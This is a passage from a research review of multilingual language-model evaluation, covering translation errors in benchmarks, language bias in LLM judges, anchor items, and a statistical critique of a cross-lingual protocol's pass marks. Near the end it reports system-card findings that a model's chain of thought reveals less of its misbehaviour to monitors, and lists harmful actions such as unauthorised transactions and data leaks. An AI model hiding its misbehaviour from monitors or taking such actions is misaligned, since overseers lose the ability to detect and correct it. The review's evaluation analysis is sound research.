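Singh and colleagues also found that the ranking of 14 models depended on the choice of questions. Compared with the ranking on the whole sample, an average of 5.7 models changed rank on the culturally sensitive questions and 3.4 on the rest. Some of this difference is expected, because the remaining questions make up 72 percent of the sample and so largely determine the overall ranking. A random 28 percent of the questions would be a better baseline for the culturally sensitive ones.

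Some faults in translated tests have nothing to do with culture. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (Thellmann, Stadler and Färber, 2026) checked EU20, a set of five English tests translated into 20 European languages with DeepL. In HellaSwag, 327 of 10,042 questions had empty answer options in at least one language. In ARC, the worked examples available for prompts mixed easy and hard questions in every language except English, so a comparison with English could involve different examples as well as a different language.

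Median automatic estimates of translation quality ranged from 0.75 for Latvian to almost 0.88 for the highest-scoring languages, including German. A model's lower score in Latvian may therefore partly reflect a worse translation. But the estimator tends to give longer texts lower scores, and comparing its results across languages requires assuming invariance, just as comparing the models' scores does.

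Machine translation can raise a model's score. On culturally sensitive questions in Yoruba, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better with machine translations than with human ones, whereas models generally did better with human translations in French. Singh and colleagues suggest that models learn low-resource languages largely from machine-translated text. If so, a machine-translated test would overstate how well they understand Yoruba as people write it.

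Human review catches many errors. Professional editors changed 38.5 percent of the machine translations they reviewed for Global MMLU in Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish, although some edits may only have improved the style. Few projects can afford professional editing in every language. For *MUBENCH*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to translate English tests into 60 other languages and to rate its own translations. People rated 2,000 samples in each of 15 languages.

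In nine languages, MuBench's translations of MMLU averaged 4.71 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, and professional translations averaged 4.74, though MuBench was clearly worse in Chinese (3.85 against 4.31). All nine languages have plenty of text available. For languages such as Khmer and Swahili, the ratings came only from GPT-4o, whose translations are probably least reliable there.

### Native questions

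Test items written originally in each language avoid translation errors and can cover local law and customs, but they do not match across languages. MSQA's Thai questions, for example, were easier than its Japanese ones, and Thellmann and colleagues note that native tests also differ in scope and in how they were built.

Researchers can compare models within a language and also check whether one model's lead over another changes between languages. If model A beats model B by ten points in Thai but trails it by ten in Japanese, differences in test difficulty are unlikely to fully explain the reversal. A change only in the size of a lead is harder to interpret, because scores bunch together when a test is very easy or very hard.

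### Filters and templates

A filter keeps the questions parallel but removes those that depend on culture. In MuBench, GPT-4o flagged translations where cultural assumptions might change the correct answer. Han and colleagues dropped a question from every language if it failed in one, which can be expensive. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, GPT-4o flagged 6 percent of the versions, but the final set lost 229 of the 817 questions, or 28 percent. (This includes questions dropped for poor translation.)

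On MMLU, GPT-4o flagged only 2 percent of the versions, and the final set lost 12 percent of the questions for all reasons combined. Both figures are far below the 28 percent that Singh and colleagues' annotators marked as culturally sensitive. The two projects were looking for different things. MuBench's filter removes questions whose correct answer changes between languages, but keeps questions that are more familiar to some cultures than to others. For example, a question about the US Constitution requires knowledge of America, but its answer stays the same in Thai. A stricter filter would make the test fairer for comparing general knowledge, but it would also remove the material needed to measure cultural alignment.

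Template-generated questions avoid most cultural content. In *Evaluating Trustworthy Multilingual Alignment in LLMs via Synthetic Natural Language Inference*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues (2026) built sentence pairs from logical patterns with words such as "all", "some" and "no". The model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct answer depends only on the pattern.

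Abdaljalil and colleagues then used machine translation to produce versions of the test in Arabic, German, French, Hindi and Swahili. They found that the translations were similar in meaning to the English sentences, with average scores from 0.81 for Arabic to 0.91 for French, but acknowledge that quantifiers and negation may still have changed. For example, if "No A are B" becomes "Not all A are B", the sentence "Some A are B" no longer contradicts it, and the answer key is wrong. Since a few patterns generate the whole test, native speakers could write each pattern directly in their language.

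The difficulty of the test also affects whether scores can be compared. Llama 3 8B's scores were stable only because it couldn't do the task in any of the six languages. It scored about 30 percent in each, and guessing would give 33 percent.

### Agreement between a judge's verdicts

A model that judges free-text answers and explanations may also behave differently in each language. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested five judges on five tasks covering 25 languages, with the same content in every language of a task. Fleiss's kappa averaged about 0.3 across very different cases.

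The judges saw only correct answers, so a judge's accuracy is the share of answers it called correct. From this share and kappa, we can calculate how often the verdicts in two languages matched.

| Judge and task | Verdicts of "correct" (%) | Fleiss's kappa | Implied agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, question answering | 97.7 | 0.14 | 96 |
| Qwen 2.5, translation | 92.4 | 0.08 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3, translation | 53.6 | 0.15 | 58 |
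| GPT-4o, summarisation | 65.6 | 0.54 | 79 |

GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.3 have almost the same kappa, but GPT-3.5's verdicts matched in 96 percent of cases and Llama's in only 58 percent. Neither figure shows whether a judge can recognise a wrong answer.

Fu and Liu found that judges' verdicts matched their English verdicts less often in low-resource languages, and that grades from 1 to 5 were generally less consistent than yes-or-no verdicts. Combining a judge's verdicts from several languages by vote always removes the disagreement, but it may lower accuracy. In *When Languages Disagree*, such a vote lowered accuracy from 58.6 to 49.0 percent on one set of questions and from 67.0 to 50.4 percent on another, and raised it by about one point on each of the other four.

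### Generous scores in lower-resource languages

A judge can also consistently favor some languages over others. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave eight judges the same requests and replies in 23 languages. Four were general models that graded replies from 1 to 5, and four were reward models, which developers train to score replies. The general models' average grades differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages. Hindi and Hebrew received some of the highest scores from both kinds of judge, while French and Italian were near the bottom. The reward models tended to give higher scores to languages with a smaller share of web text (rank correlation −0.81).

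Models usually perform worse in languages with less text, and a judge that scores replies in those languages too high can hide this weakness. If a model's replies deserve a 4.0 in English and a 3.5 in Hindi, but the judge adds half a point in Hindi, both languages get a 4.0.

Developers usually validate a judge by showing it a good and a bad reply and checking whether it scores the good one higher. This test would not detect a judge that adds the same amount to every Hindi score, because the order within each pair stays the same. The added amount would still change how many Hindi replies pass a fixed threshold. One reward model ranked 93 percent of the pairs correctly in English and 87 percent in Ukrainian, but with the same threshold for both languages, it accepted 23 percent of the English replies and 67 percent of the Ukrainian ones.

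Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-32B, with acceptance gaps of 14 to 33 points. GPT-6.1 gave nearly identical verdicts across languages, as described earlier, but those were right-or-wrong judgements, so they do not show whether its graded scores shift in this way.

One suspected cause of the bias is that judges give higher scores when they are less certain. Across languages, the reward models' scores were higher for text to which the models assigned lower probability (a correlation of 0.81 between score and improbability). Within a single language, however, less probable replies in ordinary conversations mostly received lower scores, so uncertainty explains only part of the bias.

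### Calibrating judges in each language

Since the content was the same in every language, researchers can estimate each language's bias from its average score and subtract it. Subtracting the bias reduced the gap in acceptance rates by 60.9 percent on average. The rest of the gap remained because scores are more spread out in some languages and because the bias varies from item to item. The correction also requires the system to recognise the language. When Zhou and colleagues put Hindi content inside an English prompt, a language detector classified 44 percent of the prompts as English. The acceptance rate rose from 50 to 75 percent under the English threshold.

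Researchers must estimate the correction from parallel content. If they used a model's own replies, and the Hindi replies really were worse, subtracting the difference would erase the weakness they wanted to measure.

The alternative is to compare the judge's scores with human ratings. Chung and Freienthal (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, recommend about 100 expert-rated samples per language. They had six models write customer-support dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian from the same templates, and used GPT-5 mini to score the dialogues. They report that the models' rankings for grammar were stable across languages, but their rankings for coherence in one language were almost unrelated to those in another.

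The second finding does not fit the paper's published average scores, which rank the six models in nearly the same order in all three languages. The rank correlations (Kendall's τ) calculated from those averages are between 0.8 and 0.9, but the paper reports −0.06 for Estonian and Hungarian. Rankings did change on another measure, how well the judge could recover the template's settings from a dialogue, but that may be because the models followed their instructions better in some languages.

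The recommendation is still reasonable. If the difference between the judge's score and the expert's has a standard deviation of one point, 100 samples are enough to estimate the average bias to within about 0.2 points and so detect a shift of half a point. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) also concludes that developers must validate both the judge and its prompt in each language.

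Human ratings have limits too. Chung and Freienthal's three Estonian annotators agreed only moderately on coherence, with a kappa of 0.385. Raters in different countries may also use a scale differently. Zhou and colleagues note that a restaurant with 3.5 stars on a Japanese review site can be excellent, while one with 4.5 on Google Maps in the United States is ordinary. Calibrating each judge to local raters would carry such differences into its scores, so bilingual experts should score a sample of the same content in both languages.

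These checks are scarcest for low-resource languages, where judges are least tested. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* reviewed 33 papers that used multilingual judges, and only eight of them drew at least half of their languages from low-resource ones.

### Anchor items

An *anchor item* is a question that is equally hard in the two languages being compared. Suppose a model's chance of answering the anchors correctly falls from 73 percent in English to 62 percent in Swahili. By the formula above, its ability has fallen by half a unit. If its chance on another question falls from 73 to 50 percent, a full unit, the loss of ability explains only half of the drop. The question is also half a unit harder in Swahili, which psychometricians call *differential item functioning*.

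Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, applied this idea to about 100 models on MGSM and Global MMLU. They estimated each question's difficulty separately in every language. The rank correlation between difficulties in two languages averaged about 0.5 on both tests. On MGSM, it ranged from 0.72 for German and Russian to 0.19 for French and Telugu. On Global MMLU, difficulty was more consistent for science and medicine than for other subjects. How sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones hardly carried over between languages, with a correlation of about 0.10, so a question that is useful for comparing models in English may be useless in Telugu.

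They chose as anchors the quarter of the questions whose difficulty rank varied least between languages. They conclude that the instability comes from particular questions rather than from whole languages. This method can find questions that are unusually hard or easy in one language, but a stable rank does not prove equal difficulty. If translation into Swahili made every question half a unit harder, no rank would change, and the method would count the whole shift as a loss of ability. A question may also stand out despite a perfect translation if models know less about its subject in Swahili.

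Researchers could get independent evidence for better anchors by randomly assigning bilingual people to answer each question in one of their languages, then keeping the questions that were equally hard in both. Adding these anchors to native tests would put scores from otherwise different questions on a common scale. The method would still assume that questions equally hard in both languages for bilingual people are also equally hard in both for a model. It would work less well for opinions, because bilingual people may answer a value question differently in each language, so a difference between the two versions would not prove that the translation was at fault.

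## Putting the three together: a joint protocol and its pass marks

Zaghouani wrote the 2026 protocol for social scientists who use language models to label texts, code interviews or imitate survey respondents. A political scientist might have a model label thousands of Arabic, English and French articles to find out whether newspapers in the three languages present immigration differently. If the model applies American assumptions to the Arabic articles, some of the differences it reports will come from the model, not the newspapers. Zaghouani calls these models "hermeneutic instruments", meaning that they shape how a text is interpreted, and argues that benchmark scores cannot show whether they are fit for this work.

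### The measures and the marks

The protocol starts from texts originally written in each language rather than translations. The texts should serve similar purposes in their societies, so researchers compare editorials with editorials even if their content differs. Native speakers help define the categories and label a sample of the texts.

| What researchers check | Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
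| Agreement between human annotators | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.80 for firm conclusions |
| Cultural alignment | Kullback-Leibler divergence from a population's survey answers | Below 0.1 nats |
| Cultural alignment | Earth mover's distance; Cultural Bias Score | None |
| Cross-lingual stability | Average Cohen's kappa over pairs of languages | At least 0.60 |
| Cross-lingual stability | Intraclass correlation by language | Warning above 0.10 |
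| Cross-lingual stability | Difference in performance when the task is in one language or the other | None |
| Reasoning faithfulness | Answers that stay the same under a planted cue | At least 90 percent |
| Reasoning faithfulness | Errors added to the chain of thought; comparison of reasoning across languages | None |

The two alpha thresholds come from Krippendorff. Zaghouani describes the marks for divergence and intraclass correlation as starting points that need calibration in pilot studies, and gives no derivation for the kappa mark of 0.60 or the 90 percent mark. Zaghouani also acknowledges that nobody has validated the measures in large tests across many models.

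Researchers must also try at least three wordings of every prompt, log all outputs and settings, and complete a register of seven questions, such as who defined the categories and how the project team would notice a change in the model.

Few projects have the resources for all of this, so the protocol has three tiers. Tier 1 takes a few hours. Researchers compare three prompt wordings, measure agreement between languages on as few as 20 parallel items and check some of the model's reasoning for obvious cultural mistakes. Tier 2 adds tests with local and Western names, tests with planted cues, and at least two native-speaking annotators per language, who label 100 items. Tier 3 is the full protocol, including the survey comparison, and is meant for high-stakes research.

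The tiers are ordered more by cost than by importance. Reading the model's reasoning in Tier 1 can reveal implausible explanations, but not unfaithful ones that sound plausible.

### An invented study of immigration coverage

Zaghouani illustrates the protocol with a hypothetical study and invented figures. In it, a researcher collects editorials on immigration from outlets such as Al Jazeera Arabic, The Guardian and Le Monde, and has a model identify each article's frame, the aspect of the issue it emphasises (for example, immigration as an economic burden).

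The human annotators reach an alpha of 0.74 in Arabic, 0.82 in English and 0.78 in French. The model assigns the economic burden frame to Arabic articles more often than Arabic-speaking annotators do. On 30 events that outlets in all three languages covered, its labels have a kappa of 0.72 between English and French but 0.51 between English and Arabic. Adding a suggested frame before the prompt changes 25 percent of the Arabic labels and 8 percent of the English ones. The researcher therefore adds caveats to the Arabic results and gives more weight to the comparison of English with French.

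The stability test in this example has a basic problem, because the 30 items are separate articles about the same events. Al Jazeera may write about a shipwreck as a humanitarian disaster while The Guardian writes about it as a failure of policy, and a model that labels both articles correctly will give them different labels. These differences lower kappa, even though they are what the study is looking for. The protocol defines stability for inputs with the same meaning, so the researcher would have to translate the same 30 articles into each language, with the drawbacks of translated items. Alternatively, people could label the original articles too. If their labels differ between English and Arabic as often as the model's do, the low kappa is not evidence against the model.

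### Thirty articles

Even with identical content in every language, 30 items are too few for the comparison. A kappa has an approximate standard error of

SE = √(Pₒ(1 − Pₒ) / n) / (1 − Pₑ)

where n is the number of items, and Pₒ and Pₑ are again the observed and chance agreement. Suppose the model chooses among four frames and uses each equally often, so that Pₑ is 0.25. A kappa of 0.72 then corresponds to an observed agreement of 0.25 + 0.72 × 0.75 = 0.79. The standard error is √(0.79 × 0.21 / 30) / 0.75, or 0.099, and the 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side.

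| Languages | Kappa | Observed agreement | Standard error | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and French | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.099 | 0.53 to 0.91 |
| English and Arabic | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.117 | 0.28 to 0.74 |

The intervals overlap widely. The labels match on about 24 of 30 articles in one case and 19 in the other, so the conclusion that Arabic is less stable depends on a difference of five articles. If the model used only two frames equally often, chance agreement would be 0.5 and the intervals would widen to 0.47–0.97 and 0.20–0.82.

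Two intervals can overlap even when the difference is real, so it is better to compute an interval for the difference itself. If the two kappas were independent, the interval for the difference of 0.21 would run from −0.09 to 0.51, which includes zero. They are not quite independent, because both use the same English labels, so a better method is to resample the articles repeatedly and recompute both kappas each time. On the same rough assumptions, a study would need about 125 articles to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

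Another problem is that the pass mark applies to the average kappa. The average of 0.72 and 0.51 is 0.615, just above the pass mark of 0.60. Zaghouani gives no figure for French and Arabic, but if it were 0.57 or more, the model would pass despite the weakness in Arabic that the example is meant to show. The model would fail if the mark applied to the worst pair of languages instead.

A kappa of 0.60 on the 20 items of Tier 1 has an interval from 0.33 to 0.87. That is narrow enough to detect gross instability, which is all Zaghouani claims Tier 1 can do.

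### Agreement between annotators

*Krippendorff's alpha* compares the disagreement that annotators show with the disagreement expected by chance:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Suppose two people label ten articles as "economic" or "humanitarian". They both label four articles "economic" and four "humanitarian", and they disagree on the other two, so Dₒ is 0.2. Each label occurs ten times among the 20 labels. Two labels drawn at random from the 20 differ with probability 2 × (10/20) × (10/19), or 0.526, which is Dₑ. Alpha is then 1 − 0.2/0.526, or 0.62. Agreement on eight of ten articles would therefore fall below even the lower of Krippendorff's marks. Unlike Cohen's kappa, alpha allows any number of annotators and missing labels, and on an ordered scale it can count a disagreement between close labels as smaller than one between distant labels.

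For two annotators and a reasonable number of items, alpha and kappa are nearly equal, so the formula above gives a rough interval. With 100 articles, as in Tier 2, and four equally common frames, the intervals would be 0.64 to 0.84 for Arabic, 0.73 to 0.91 for English and 0.68 to 0.88 for French. All three include 0.80. Zaghouani considers the English labels good enough for firm conclusions and the French ones only for exploratory work, but the difference between their scores, 0.82 and 0.78, amounts to about three articles in a hundred.

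The protocol also requires higher agreement between two annotators who read the same language (0.67) than between a model's labels in two languages (0.60). Zaghouani doesn't explain why, although the cross-lingual comparison is arguably harder.

### What 0.1 nats allows

The mark for cultural alignment can fail a perfect model. Suppose a model's true distribution of answers is identical to the population's, and a researcher estimates it from n sampled answers to a question with k options. Sampling noise alone then produces an average divergence of roughly

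(k − 1) / (2n)

The World Values Survey uses ten-point scales for questions such as whether abortion is justifiable. With 50 samples on such a scale, the noise is 9/100, or 0.09 nats, which is almost the whole allowance of 0.1. The perfect model would exceed the allowance on about 35 percent of these questions. On questions with four options, the noise is 0.03 nats and the perfect model would exceed the allowance on only about 2 percent. The researcher would need 450 samples to reduce the noise on a ten-point scale to 0.01 nats.

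These figures assume that every option is fairly common. Zaghouani puts the population's distribution first in the divergence, so the result is infinite if any option never appears in the model's sampled answers. An option that the model picks 2 percent of the time has a 36 percent chance of never appearing in 50 samples. The protocol doesn't specify how many answers to sample or how to handle missing options, and both choices can decide whether a model passes. Researchers can avoid the problem if they have direct access to the model's option probabilities.

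At the same time, the mark permits errors that many people would find serious. If a population splits evenly between yes and no, a model that says yes 70 percent of the time passes with a divergence of 0.087. If 5 percent of a population hold a view, a model that expresses it 0.3 percent of the time also passes, with a divergence of 0.095.

Agreement with Arabic-speaking annotators is also more direct evidence for this task than agreement with survey answers. Someone who labels Egyptian editorials does not have to share Egyptians' opinions, and a model that matches their survey answers may still mislabel the editorials. The survey comparison makes more sense when researchers use a model to imitate respondents.

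### Three languages and one variance

To estimate the intraclass correlation, a researcher needs the variance of the languages' averages, and three languages give only three averages. If these are a random sample from a normal distribution, the 95 percent confidence interval for that distribution's variance runs from 0.27 to 39.5 times the estimate.

Suppose the estimated correlation in the study of Arabic, English and French is exactly 0.10, the warning level. Even if the researcher knew each language's average perfectly, the interval for the correlation would extend from 0.03 to 0.81. With ten languages, it would extend from 0.05 to 0.27. The researcher could learn almost nothing about languages in general from the three-language estimate, and a list of the three averages would be more useful.

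The threshold is hard to justify. Zaghouani refers to conventions in reliability research, but these usually grade agreement between raters, where a high correlation is desirable, while here a high value is the warning sign. The threshold may also be too lenient, since accuracy in two languages can differ by 20 points without exceeding it.

### The 90 percent rule

Zaghouani introduces the planted-cue test by saying that faithfulness is compromised if the answer changes and the explanation does not acknowledge the cue's influence. The pass mark, however, counts only how many answers stay the same, which measures robustness. Disclosure concerns the answers that change, as the two-by-two table for the Lyon case showed. GPT-2 would pass easily because the cue hardly ever changed its answers.

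In the invented study, the model changes 25 percent of its Arabic labels and 8 percent of its English ones. Zaghouani calls this "language-dependent faithfulness", but it is language-dependent suggestibility. Whether the model is also less faithful in Arabic depends on how often its Arabic explanations mention the suggested frame, which the example does not give.

The rule also needs a baseline, because a model's answers to individual questions often vary between identical runs. If 10 percent of its labels change between such runs, it is already on the borderline before the researcher plants a cue. On the other hand, a suggestion chosen at random from four frames will match the model's own label about a quarter of the time, and these cases count as stable however suggestible the model is. Small samples also make the result less reliable, since with 30 items, a model that changes its answer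 20 percent of the time still has about a one in eight chance of passing.

The other two faithfulness tests have no pass mark, and the invented study uses neither. A model that gave every article the same label would score perfectly on the planted-cue test but fail when the researcher corrupted its reasoning, so there is good reason to run both tests.

### Reading the scores together

Suppose 30 percent of Americans and 80 percent of Egyptians agree with a survey statement. A model that agrees 30 percent of the time in both English and Arabic is stable across the two languages, but its answers are 0.53 nats from the Egyptians' answers. The table compares this model, P, with three other invented ones. Each distance in the table is between the model's answers to the Arabic questions and the Egyptians' answers.

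| Model | Distance (nats) | Kappa, English and Arabic | Answers unchanged by a cue (percent) | Changed answers whose explanation mentions the cue (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.53 | 0.95 | 97 | 50 |
| Q | 0.05 | 0.45 | 95 | 50 |
| R | 0.05 | 0.85 | 75 | 90 |
| S | 0.05 | 0.85 | 92 | 5 |

Model P gives the American answer in every language. A researcher who looked only at kappa would choose it for its stability, even though it consistently gives Arabic speakers the wrong country's answer. Developers can also make a model more like P by accident, as Han and colleagues did when they brought a model's languages closer together.

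Model Q's Arabic answers fit Egypt, but its English answers often differ. This could be suitable adaptation or instability. If its English answers match those of Americans, adaptation is the better explanation. The researcher should also ask the same Arabic questions twice. If the two Arabic runs have a kappa of only 0.50, and Arabic and English have a kappa of 0.45, the change of language accounts for little of the disagreement.

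Instability can lower the alignment score as well. Rystrøm and colleagues found that repeated samples of human survey answers correlated with each other at 0.66 to 0.84, depending on the country, and that the language models they tested were much less consistent. They warn that an apparent improvement in alignment may only mean that a model's answers have become less variable. A standard formula from psychological testing shows how large this effect can be:

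observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of model × reliability of survey)

If the survey's reliability is 0.8 and the model's is 0.4, their results will correlate at 0.57 even if the model's values match the population's perfectly. If a later version has the same values but a reliability of 0.7, the correlation rises to 0.75. A developer could easily report this increase as an improvement in cultural alignment.

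Models R and S show why the 90 percent rule can pick the wrong model. R fails because cues change 25 of every 100 answers, but its explanations omit the cue in only 2.5 of those. S passes every mark, although its explanations omit the cue in 7.6 of the 8 answers per 100 that cues change. R is therefore the safer choice for a researcher who relies on explanations to find suspicious labels, while someone who uses only the labels would prefer S.

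### A pass mark or a profile

If researchers fix a pass mark before running the test, they cannot decide afterwards that a kappa of 0.51 is good enough. Reviewers can also check the result without being experts in measurement. A pass mark requires researchers to reach a decision, whereas they can attach any conclusion they like to a long table of scores. Without a rough rule, a small project may do no evaluation at all.

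The argument against a universal pass mark is that a single figure hides too much. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 53.56 percent on the English version of BLEnD's everyday-knowledge questions before Soegeng and colleagues trained it. It would pass a mark of 50, but it scored 82.86 on the United States, 35.38 on northern Nigeria, and below 50 on six of the 16 countries and regions. Someone who plans to use it in Nigeria needs the Nigerian score. The right mark also depends on what the model is for. A low kappa is serious in a study that compares countries, but may not matter in one that uses only French texts.

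Zaghouani's protocol combines pass marks with a profile, since it sets thresholds but also requires separate results for each language. The profile would make the better standard report, because readers can apply their own thresholds to it and can't work out the separate results from a pass alone. It should include the number of items, an interval for each score and the agreement between repeated runs.

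Researchers can then set pass marks based on how much error their study can tolerate. Suppose 30 percent of the articles in both Arabic and English use the economic burden frame, and the model recognises it in 85 percent of them. It wrongly finds the frame in 5 percent of the other English articles and 20 percent of the other Arabic ones. The model will report the frame in 29 percent of English articles and 39.5 percent of Arabic ones, a difference of 10.5 points where none exists. If the researcher expects newspapers to differ by about ten points, this model is unusable whatever its kappa. To measure these error rates, the researcher needs human labels for a sample in each language, which would also allow a correction. Zaghouani cites work by Egami and colleagues, who showed that ignoring such labelling errors can badly bias later statistics and developed a method that uses human labels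 to adjust for them.

The pass mark should also account for sampling error. If the lower end of the interval must exceed 0.60, an observed kappa of 0.72 is enough only with at least about 80 articles, under the assumptions above.

### What developers report by language

Most social scientists use models that companies built, so developers could save them a good deal of work by reporting results by language. Developers usually publish a *system card*, which describes how they tested a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers monitorability, a property close to faithfulness that describes how well a monitoring system can detect misbehaviour. Astra's chain of thought contains less evidence of its misbehaviour than earlier models' chains did. Astra can also complete many more tasks than they could without writing any reasoning, so its answers may depend less on a written chain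 when it does produce one. The card's overview does not break these findings down by language, so it does not show whether a monitor would miss more in Arabic than in English.

The card reports other results as totals or by type of behaviour. For example, its table of harmful actions in simulated workplaces lists unauthorised transactions separately from data leaks. For HealthBench, the medical test that penalised advice suited to Indian women, OpenAI gives one score per version, such as 64.7 for the clinicians' version. A breakdown by language or country would show whether that score holds for patients outside the United States. The breakdown would also need regular updating, since OpenAI has already launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' benchmark page *GPT-6 Astra*.

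Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports in its executive summary that the model was slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Claude Opus 5. The summary does not compare this result across languages. Even-handedness also differs from matching a population's opinions, because a model that presents both sides equally will not match a country where 80 percent of people take one side.

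Comparisons by language are feasible for a large developer. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) includes tests that OpenAI developed with outside researchers and people who knew the languages, covering Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba. It reports that GPT-4o narrowed the accuracy gap between these languages and English. An accuracy gap does not measure item-by-item consistency.
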